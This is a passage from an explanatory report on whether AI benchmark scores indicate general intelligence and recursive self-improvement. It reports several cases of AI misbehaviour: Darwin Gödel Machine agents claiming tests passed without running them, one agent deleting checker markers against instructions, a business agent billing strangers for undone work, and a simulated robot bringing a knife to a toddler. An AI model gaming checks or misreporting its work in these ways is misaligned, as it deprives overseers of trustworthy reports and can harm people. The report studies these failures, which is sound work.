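| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reaction speed | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

In this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. It is 0.56 for puzzles and vocabulary (0.8 × 0.7), and 0.32 for puzzles and reaction speed. If scores are normally distributed, someone two standard deviations above average on puzzles has about a 91% chance of being above average in vocabulary, and about a 75% chance for reaction speed. One reasoning test therefore predicts a good deal, but it predicts some abilities much better than others.

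The general factor, g, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that it strongly predicts job performance, education and health.

Psychologists still disagree about what g is. It may be a single capacity, such as how efficiently a brain works. But Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor also appears if each test draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. A third possibility is that abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics book. Which account is right hardly matters for predicting how people will do, but it does matter for AI models, because they don't develop the way children do.

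### The same pattern in AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 language models in March 2024 and removed near-copies, which left 591. Later studies found the same pattern in newer models. The table's last column shows the share of the variation in scores that the largest factor accounts for.

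| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, for comparison | – | – | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac (2023) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer (2026) | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu (2026) | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The third AI study in the table is *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and the last is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). The percentages come from different tests and slightly different calculations, so the differences between them mean little. But in every study, the models' scores correlate with one another at least as strongly as people's do.

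Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal to call this pattern "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Weak models could then have AGI, just as young children have a general factor. This usage is consistent, but it has almost nothing to do with what Brockman meant. Ilić and Gignac prefer "artificial general ability", and they leave open whether the tests measured intelligence or only what the models had learned.

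In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used the pattern to predict how models would do on other tasks. They condensed each model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and based their predictions on these, as Kearns (2026) describes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

Zhu's study comes closest to testing whether exam-style benchmarks predict useful work. Four of its 12 benchmarks, including OpenAI's GDPval, imitate professional tasks or the use of software tools. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the models' average on the other 11. The predictions accounted for 77% of the variation in scores. This supports the second inference, although each prediction could draw on the other three work benchmarks, which made the scores easier to predict.

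However, Zhu's other eight benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding facts in long texts and following instructions. None is a game with unknown rules, so the study gives no loading for ARC-AGI-3. The loading may be modest, since Astra's huge lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 did not appear in Artificial Analysis's index of many benchmarks. But Epoch AI's index ranked Astra first, so this comparison is inconclusive.

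### Epoch AI's single scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Few models have been tested on all 41, so Epoch AI compares the benchmarks' difficulty using models tested on several. If a model gets 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is probably harder, and Epoch AI accounts for that difficulty when rating a model tested only on the second. Epoch AI can also use an index value to estimate the score a model at that level would get on each benchmark.

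A single number can summarize a model's performance across benchmarks because the scores are strongly correlated. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

The index ranks models well but has no natural units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. There is also no value at which a model becomes generally intelligent.

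In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the general dimension accounted for only about half of the variation in benchmark scores. The next-largest dimension was barely distinguishable from chance. Models high on it were good at working with software tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI links this pattern to Anthropic's decision to concentrate on programming agents.

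### Tasks that every model fails

A general factor describes differences between test-takers. If everyone in a study can tie a shoelace, they all get the same score on a shoelace test, and those scores cannot correlate with anything. Intelligence tests therefore leave out the many things that nearly every adult can do, such as remembering this morning's conversation or noticing that a customer is annoyed. A high score predicts good work in an office partly because the people who take the test already have these abilities.

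An AI model's high score on one test doesn't guarantee that it has other abilities. In the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 was excellent at mathematics but scored zero for long-term memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy person.

A task that every model fails has no more effect on a factor analysis than one that every model passes. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that no model got a single piece of laundry into a washing machine. If Zhu had added the number of pieces loaded as a thirteenth benchmark, every model would have scored zero, and the general factor in the other 12 would have been just as strong.

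A factor score also gives a model's position among other models, rather than the share of tasks it can do. Suppose models finish an average of 5% of the tasks on a hard test, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. A model two standard deviations above average would be outstanding compared with the others, but would finish only 11% of the tasks.

Even a perfect general factor would show only that the model that is best at one thing is probably also best at others. That model may still be very bad at some of them, so the factor would not show that the best models have general intelligence.

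### Release dates, size and targeted training

AI companies improve their models on many tasks at once, so a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything. That alone produces high correlations between test scores, even when the tests measure unrelated abilities. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to be careful with benchmarks whose results span several years.

Krakauer and Zhu both checked how much of the general factor the trend over time explains. When Krakauer subtracted that trend from each benchmark's scores, the largest factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu did a similar calculation using only the variation that the benchmarks have in common, and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to be sure of the size of the drop. Most of the general factor therefore remains. Zhu points out that the subtraction also removes real progress, so it may correct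 too much.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as companies specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contained just four models. Zhu's 96 model configurations, from a July 2026 leaderboard, show no such drop.

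Model size may also explain part of the correlation between tests. Kearns found that the largest factor mostly reflected the number of parameters in a model. Zhu found that subtracting the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of explaining the scores of more than 4,000 models. They adopted one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, and found that larger models can do better on one benchmark while doing worse on another.

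The link with size is a weak objection by itself. If making a network bigger improves it at almost everything, that looks more like a general ability than a statistical accident. The objection would be stronger if companies had to pay for each ability separately.

Epoch AI describes these two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single underlying ability controls performance on unrelated tasks, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In the contingent world, developers work separately on programming, mathematics and other skills because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the deep world is the only one in which a puzzle score predicts success on a task that no developer has worked on.

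Epoch AI treats "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Claude's strength at programming did not make it exceptional at advanced mathematics. That was in 2025, and newer models may have different strengths. Even if a later Claude excelled at both, the question would remain open, because Anthropic might have worked on mathematics separately.

Language models control robots by writing programs, so a model that is good at programming should also be good with robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models and found that this is mostly true, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points better with robots than its programming scores predicted, on a scale where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by ten. General intelligence, as measured by Artificial Analysis's index, did not explain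 the gap. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was far better at programming than its predecessor in the comparison, Gemini 4 Argon, but only 70 points better with robots.

According to Playground, some companies have probably trained their models specifically to control robots, though public results cannot establish this. Skill at programming carries over to controlling robots, but if Playground is right, the biggest recent gains came from training models specifically for that task.

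### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and machines

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic test written in English lacks it for native speakers and recent immigrants. Someone who is good at arithmetic but cannot read the questions will score low, so the score measures English as well as arithmetic.

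AI models differ from people much more than groups of people differ from each other. Most adults find it hard to repeat a list of 12 digits, and those who do it well tend to reason better. A tape recorder can repeat the list perfectly, but the test is valid for people because of how human memory works, and that reason doesn't apply to the recorder.

If one scale of ability fitted both people and models, tasks that are easier for people would usually be easier for models too. Nearly every adult can load a washing machine, but very few can solve a research-level mathematics problem. Astra scored 98% on a set of such problems, while the updated GPT-6.2 Astra got no laundry into the machine. No single ranking of these tasks by difficulty therefore fits both people and models.

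The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists spent decades finding tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set, just as children need different tests from adults. It also notes that one study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić and Gignac found one. The number of factors depends partly on which tests and models researchers include, and on their rule for deciding how many factors to keep.

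Unless ARC-AGI-3 measures the same thing in the same way in models and people, the strong correlations between reasoning tests and other abilities in people can't be used to interpret a model's high score. Correlations between models' scores on different tests are a better guide, but they cover mainly the text-based tasks that benchmark makers have chosen.

### Ability scales based on the tasks

Another approach starts from what each task requires instead of how test-takers compare. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, sets out 18 scales for abilities and kinds of knowledge. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, with a language model rating every task from 0 to 5 on each scale. A tricky probability question might get 4 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds.

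Comparing these ratings with a system's successes and failures gives a profile of its abilities. If it usually solves tasks that need level 3 in quantitative reasoning but fails at level 4, it will probably fail a new task that needs level 4. Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor built on the ratings works well for unseen tasks, including those from new benchmarks. The levels do not depend on which other models or people took the tests, so even a task that every system fails can be rated.

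On these scales, a game from ARC-AGI-3 would probably rate high for abstraction and spatial reasoning, and close to zero for scientific knowledge, verbal expression and understanding other people. A system that wins the game shows a high level of the first two abilities, but the game doesn't measure the others. A profile based on many kinds of task would support much broader predictions than a score on one test, however high.

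But a profile leaves out any ability its scales don't cover. None of the 16 scales in *Scales++* covers handling objects or remembering what was learned last week, so two tasks could get identical ratings even though one of them also requires a steady hand.

### Games, laundry and real businesses

By late 2026, the top-scoring models on ARC-AGI-3 had also taken tests that required them to control a robot or run a company. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below are for the hidden games with the more favourable harness. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is an inference from the published figures.

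| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 97.7% |
| Simulated robot tasks | 61 of 100 | 43 of 100 |
| Businesses that made a profit | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Sales | 0 | 11 |

For the robot test, Artificial Analysis gave each model control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and programs it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

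GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at four tasks: playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts. Loading a dishwasher was almost as hard as laundry, and all the models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts.

These failures may have little to do with reasoning. Artificial Analysis gives no results for people steering the same robot by writing programs, and they might also do poorly with the laundry. Still, someone who wanted the robot to do housework could not rely on the ARC-AGI-3 score.

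The safety experiment in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) separates reasoning from setting more cleanly. It gave five Claude models the same everyday situations as written descriptions and as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. In the simulations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so that rate is not typical. Still, the good judgement the models showed in writing did not carry over to the same situations in simulation.

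The business test came from Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three models each started five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a web browser, and no human help was allowed. All 15 lost money. In the results on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the businesses made 12 sales in total and lost a combined $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models.

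GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. It spent little on advertising and sold nothing. It interpreted its rule to deliver within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, with products such as same-day funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4% for a typical business run by people.

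An earlier experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), had worse results. It gave seven models $300 each for 72 hours, and they earned nothing. One invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and another put itself to sleep for over 40 hours.

Three days is very little time to start a business, and many competent people would also have lost money. Neither test included people working under the same rules. The failures that matter most are those a sensible employee would avoid, such as refusing willing customers or billing strangers, because the short deadline does not excuse them.

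On the other side, Andon Labs has had an AI agent running a vending machine at Anthropic's office for about a year, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Andon Labs runs a platform for autonomous companies, so it has an interest in such claims, but it also published unflattering results from its own business test. Running an established shop in one office is much more predictable than inventing a business from scratch, and models may already be good at the first and poor at the second.

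People's abilities are uneven too, and many good mathematicians would be bad shopkeepers. The difference is that a mathematician can usually learn to run a till within a few days. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test of this kind of learning, in which models repeatedly played a complex board game. In July, Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models improved with experience. The models that solved ARC-AGI-3 came later and may do better.

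Robot skills are improving fast. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time on a quarter of the tasks in August 2026 and on 43% by late November. But on one set of real robots, the best language model still finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115.

### Knowledge and checkable answers

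In its report on the 2025 contest, ARC Prize argued that AI's abilities are so uneven because it reasons reliably only in domains that the model already knows a lot about and where the answers can be checked. People can often reason well about things they have just encountered.

The explanation makes sense because companies train reasoning models on the models' own successful attempts, so they need a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A program can check a formal proof or run a piece of code in seconds, which lets a model practise on millions of examples. Business plans can't be checked this way, and people couldn't mark enough of them to give a model the same amount of practice.

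Mathematics fits this account well. The models have read an enormous amount of it, and proofs can be checked. The businesses fit too, if "checkable" means having quick, plentiful feedback. Profit is easy to measure, but a business that makes four sales in 77 hours produces very little feedback.

Robots' failures are harder for the thesis to explain, because software can tell whether a shirt is in the drum and a simulator can repeat the attempt as often as a developer likes. ARC Prize would have to say that the models lacked knowledge of how cloth and robot hands behave. That is plausible, and the thesis would predict the rapid gains that Playground attributes to specialised training. But if every failure in a checkable domain counts as missing knowledge, no failure there could count against the thesis.

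ARC-AGI-3 is the most interesting case because its designers tried to make knowledge useless. If Astra had little experience of similar games, it reasoned well without the knowledge it should need according to the thesis, so the thesis is wrong or at least out of date. If OpenAI trained it on thousands of games made in-house, the result is compatible with the thesis.

Researchers could test the thesis by choosing pairs of tasks in advance. Models would have plenty of relevant knowledge for both tasks in a pair, but software could check the answers to only one. For example, one pair could be writing a program that passes a set of tests and writing a training plan that a company's new staff find useful six months later. If models reach expert level on the checkable task in most pairs but stay well below it on the other, the thesis is right about checking. If they do equally well on both, a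 high score on a checkable test is a better guide to general ability than ARC Prize believes.

Epoch AI suggests testing the second inference more directly by finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. It sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. Also, benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract the most attention. The second difficulty also applies to the laundry and the 15 businesses, since a test that the models had passed easily would have received less news coverage. To get a fair sample, someone would need to draw the tasks at random from a long list of things people do, before any model had tried them.

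## What self-improvement means, and systems that improve on a benchmark

The third inference is from general intelligence to self-improvement. Researchers use "self-improvement" for everything from correcting a wrong answer to designing a better AI model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that labels such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" group together projects with very different ambitions. Four meanings matter for claims about benchmarks.

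| Meaning | What improves | What carries over to the next task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer revision | The answer to one task | Nothing |
| Self-training | The model's parameters | A model that has learned from its own attempts |
| Harness rewriting | The software around the model | A new version of that software |
| Recursive self-improvement | The ability to make further improvements | A successor that makes the next improvement more easily |

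Two other surveys, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), similarly distinguish changes that last for one task from changes that persist, and treat recursive self-improvement as something beyond both.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses the term for any process in which a system helps to modify itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised version afterwards. Harness rewriting easily meets that definition. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky also required the changes to expand the system's capacity to improve, not only its performance on tasks. A company can therefore claim recursive self-improvement in the weaker sense and have readers understand the stronger one.

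### Revising one answer

Refinement loops, which check and revise a system's answers, suit ARC puzzles because each puzzle comes with solved examples. Software can check in a fraction of a second whether a candidate program turns every example input into the right output. *ARC Prize 2025* describes loops that revise instructions written in English, programs written in Python, or the parameters of a network that trains on a single puzzle.

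Reasoning models also revise their answers as they think. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Longer reasoning allows more exploring and checking, although it was not necessary for this puzzle.

The word "recursive" in Tiny Recursive Model refers to this kind of repeated revision, in which the network improves its answer but does not design a better network.

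A loop that revises only the answer does not change the model, the check or the loop itself, so the system is no better at the start of the next puzzle than it was at the start of the last. Developers can reuse the loop on other tasks, but only where something outside the model can check the answers. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models without outside feedback largely could not correct their own reasoning, and sometimes made it worse.

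Extra attempts also help less and less. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) found that a model with 7 billion parameters stopped improving on ARC-AGI-1 after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle.

### Poetiq's claim

Poetiq's refinement loop for ARC-AGI-2 is the best-known case of a developer presenting a benchmark gain as recursive self-improvement. Poetiq announced its results in November 2025. In a January 2026 press release, its co-chief executive, Shumeet Baluja, said the company had "used recursive self-improvement to produce specialized agents in a matter of hours" for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

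Poetiq describes two processes, a loop that revises answers to a puzzle and a "meta-system" that builds such loops. If the meta-system works as described, it belongs with harness rewriting, because it produces software the company can reuse.

ARC Prize (2025) verified the loop's score of 54% and its cost of $31 per puzzle, about 38 times the $0.81 it cost without the loop. That was still a good price for the time. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% at $77 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq later reported 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but according to The Decoder, this figure did not come from ARC Prize's official hidden set.

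A score on hidden puzzles is good evidence that the loop works, but it doesn't show how the loop was created. Engineers could have written the same software by hand, and it would have scored the same 54%, so ARC Prize's verification does not extend to the claim about recursive self-improvement.

Poetiq made the claim again in 2026 for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. It said its meta-system had built a harness using only Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the harness raised that model's score from 78.6% to 90.9%. The same harness also worked well with other models, raising GPT-5.5 from 89.6% to 93.9% and the open model Kimi K2.6 from 50.0% to 79.9%. Poetiq now had results on two quite different kinds of problem, which suggests that its way of building harnesses isn't limited to grid puzzles. But each harness is specific to its task, and both tasks have answers that software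 can check. Poetiq's figures also don't show that building the first harness made the second easier to build, which is the evidence a claim of self-improvement needs.

### Learning from its own attempts

Pourcel and colleagues built a system called SOAR, which changes the model itself. It runs in rounds:

1. For each puzzle, a language model writes 3,000 Python programs and then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the promising ones.
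2. Software runs the programs and records what each one produces.
3. SOAR turns failures into new puzzles. A program that colours the shortest bar red is wrong if the longest bar should turn red, but it is a perfect solution to a puzzle about the shortest bar.
4. The model trains on up to 50 of these puzzle-and-program pairs per original puzzle, half from the best programs and half from the worst. It also trains on examples of successful repairs.
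5. The trained model starts the next round.

The third step matters because early models solve few puzzles, so their successes alone would give them little to learn from.

SOAR ran for four rounds on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. It then ran for two more rounds on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, without seeing their answers. The table gives scores on the evaluation puzzles before and after training, with the same number of attempts each time.

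| Model | Search without training | After SOAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 19.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 25.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 26.3% | 45.5% |

SOAR's final score of 52% came from a vote across all five models. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that score as a gain, writing that SOAR improved performance "by up to 52%", but no single model gained more than 23 percentage points.

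These gains are large, and more searching with an unchanged model would not have produced them. It is less clear how far they count as self-improvement. In one comparison, the smallest model scored 19.9% after training only on its own attempts, and 33.0% after training on attempts pooled from all five models. The pool also included attempts from more rounds, so the difference isn't entirely due to the other models, but much of the small model's improvement probably came from the larger models' attempts.

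People also chose the search procedure, the number of attempts and, after comparing several options, the rule for picking training examples. None of these changed as SOAR ran. SOAR's skill carried over from the training puzzles to the evaluation puzzles, which have different rules. Pourcel and colleagues tested it only on ARC.

Pourcel and colleagues describe a virtuous cycle in which a better model finds better training data. The cycle is real, but the gains shrank from round to round. They suspect that the model's programs became too alike to produce new ideas.

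### An agent that rewrites its own harness

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming benchmarks.

Their system starts with one programming agent, which consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

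1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. High scorers have a better chance, as do agents with few offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt up to 200.
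5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last rule lets the system recover when performance drops. Two of the best agent's ancestors performed worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to real Python projects. The original agent had solved 20%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents in conditions not included in the run, such as on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages.

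| Condition | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after a run on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after a run on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements therefore worked on more than one set of tasks and with more than one model, but all the tasks were programming tasks, and the transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weak.

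Part of the rise from 20% to 50% comes from a low starting point. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the first agent a crude harness that could change a file only by overwriting the entire file. One of the most useful modifications let the agent replace a single passage instead. Human developers had built such tools long before. The best agent ended up roughly level with the leading open-source agent and behind the best commercial ones.

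In a control experiment, the original agent made all the modifications instead of its improved descendants. Scores rose at first and then quickly tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is evidence that the later agents were better at improving agents as well as at fixing software. Among the results from SOAR, Poetiq, and Zhang and colleagues, this one comes closest to recursive self-improvement.

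However, the language model, the benchmark and the procedure for choosing parents never changed. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept producing improvements. University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) reports that such systems generally improve for a while and then plateau, at a level that depends on how good the system is and how well its builders measure improvement. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, measures improvement differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the machine's search as guided by a score for an agent's whole line of descendants, which is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires than the agent's own score.

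### What an exact score does for a loop

SOAR produced 2.4 million programs in each round on the training puzzles. That was too many for people to mark, but software could do it by checking whether each program's output matched the correct grid. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that drive self-improvement by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that researchers have generally demonstrated stronger improvement with more reliable signals.

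The same dependence limits what success shows. A loop improves whatever its score rewards, and the score may only approximate what people want. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, separates two properties of a test:

- A test is **sound** if everything that passes it meets the goal.
- A test is **complete** if everything that meets the goal passes it.

Suppose the goal is a program that sorts any list, and the test consists of ten lists. The test is complete because every correct program passes, but it is not sound because a program that only stores the ten sorted lists also passes. If storing the lists takes less work than writing a real sorting program, a search for the easiest way to pass will find the program that stores them.

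ARC's solved examples are an unsound test in the same way, because a program can fit all of them and still give the wrong final grid. On 21 of the 400 evaluation puzzles, SOAR's models produced the right grid in at least one attempt, but SOAR selected wrong grids by a vote that favoured programs that fitted the examples.

Zhang and colleagues saw a more striking failure when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and that they had passed, when it had not run them. To catch this, the harness added a special marker to the log whenever the model actually used a tool. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. Agents could score at most 2.

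One agent reached 1.67 by detecting and removing some of the invented output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by deleting the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checker then had nothing to find, and the model could go on inventing results. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the search selects for high scores. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such exploits were more common when the agents could see it.

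Someone who saw only the scores would have picked the second agent as the winner, even though a look at its code would have revealed the problem at once.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has three stated steps and one that Good left unstated:

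1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. *Unstated:* each new machine is in turn a good enough designer to keep the process going.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many quotations omit that condition, but *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

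The definition in the first step requires a system to be far better than everyone at everything, whereas AGI only has to match a well-educated adult. Reaching AGI would therefore not by itself satisfy the first step of Good's argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills this gap by adding the premise that if people build human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as a training process they can lengthen or refine, then extending it should soon produce AI above the human level. This is plausible for today's models, which developers do improve this way.

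The second step is hard to deny. The third is only that the machine *could* design better machines. Chalmers allows that disasters, a lack of motivation or people's deliberate efforts could prevent this.

Most of the dispute is about the unstated step. It assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, however long the process runs. Neither Good's reasoning nor a high score on a reasoning test shows which of these cases is closer to the truth.

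Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require general intelligence. It needs only an ability that amplifies itself (he suggests programming) and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The argument also doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the feedback could run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents and computers.

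Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the unstated step a measurable definition. A system shows "positive recursive gain" if the next improvement is cheaper for the successor it helped to build. The successor either needs less effort for a gain of similar size or achieves a bigger gain on the same budget. Recursive self-improvement is a chain of such gains over several generations, all judged the same way.

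Suppose a system uses 1,000 hours of computing to produce a successor that is 5% better. If the successor needs 800 hours for another 5% improvement, there is a recursive gain. If it needs 1,300 hours, there is none, even though the successor beats its predecessor on every benchmark. For this reason, Sunehag measures each improvement against the system that made it. A fixed target, such as 50% on SWE-bench, can become easier to reach while the next improvement becomes harder to make.

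People now often use the term more loosely. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes it as "when AI systems help train their successors", and remarks that OpenAI seems to have adopted it as its "new AGI". Systems that help in this way might make each new improvement easier, or they might only slow the rate at which improvements get harder. The definition in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also requires the improved systems to help research even more than their predecessors did.

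### Early working parts

Defenders of the term "self-improvement" can reply that SOAR, Poetiq's meta-system and the Darwin Gödel Machine are early working parts of the process I. J. Good described, and that nobody should expect the first versions to run without people.

Self-training improves a model, harness rewriting improves the tools it works with, and a developer could combine the two. Zhang and colleagues thought an agent might eventually rewrite the program that trains its own language model, but they left this out of their system because of the cost and complexity. Chen and colleagues add that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has discovered algorithms that feed back into the infrastructure used to develop AI. If programming ability helps a system become better at programming, gains on SWE-bench are much more relevant to Good's argument than gains on grid puzzles.

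The reply shows that the parts now exist, which was not true in 1965, but it doesn't show that they will speed each other up once connected. SOAR's gains shrank, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relied throughout on a model that people had trained. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that model with a newer one, the best agent's score rose from 50% to 59.5%, but this improvement came from outside the self-improvement loop.

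Researchers could use Zhang and colleagues' archive to test directly for recursive self-improvement. They could take the agents from rounds 0, 20, 40 and 60, ask each to produce a successor with a tenth fewer failures than its own on a fresh set of tasks, and compare the resources each attempt used. If later agents needed fewer resources, that would be evidence of recursive self-improvement, at least in programming. If they needed more, the system would have become worse at improving itself even as its programming improved.

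## Whether test results show that AI is speeding up its own development

The third inference is about AI development as a whole, which takes place in companies with many employees and a limited supply of chips. AI systems can do part of that work without making it much faster. They can also speed it up once without causing the continuing acceleration that Good's intelligence explosion requires.

### What continued acceleration requires

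Economists who study research use a simple model of how progress depends on effort. If A is the capability of the best AI systems, then:

growth rate of A = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ A^β

- **λ (lambda)** measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same computers. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress 1.52 times as fast.
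- **β (beta)** measures how much harder further improvements become as A rises, since researchers tend to find the easy ones first. If β is 0.5, a doubling of A cuts the speed of progress to 71% of what it was, for the same effort.

If AI systems do the research, research effort grows with A. Substituting A for research effort makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

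| λ | β | λ − β | Growth rate after A doubles | Growth rate after A rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | Up 7% | Up 26% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | Down 7% | Down 21% |

In the last row, AI systems do all the research and keep getting better, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

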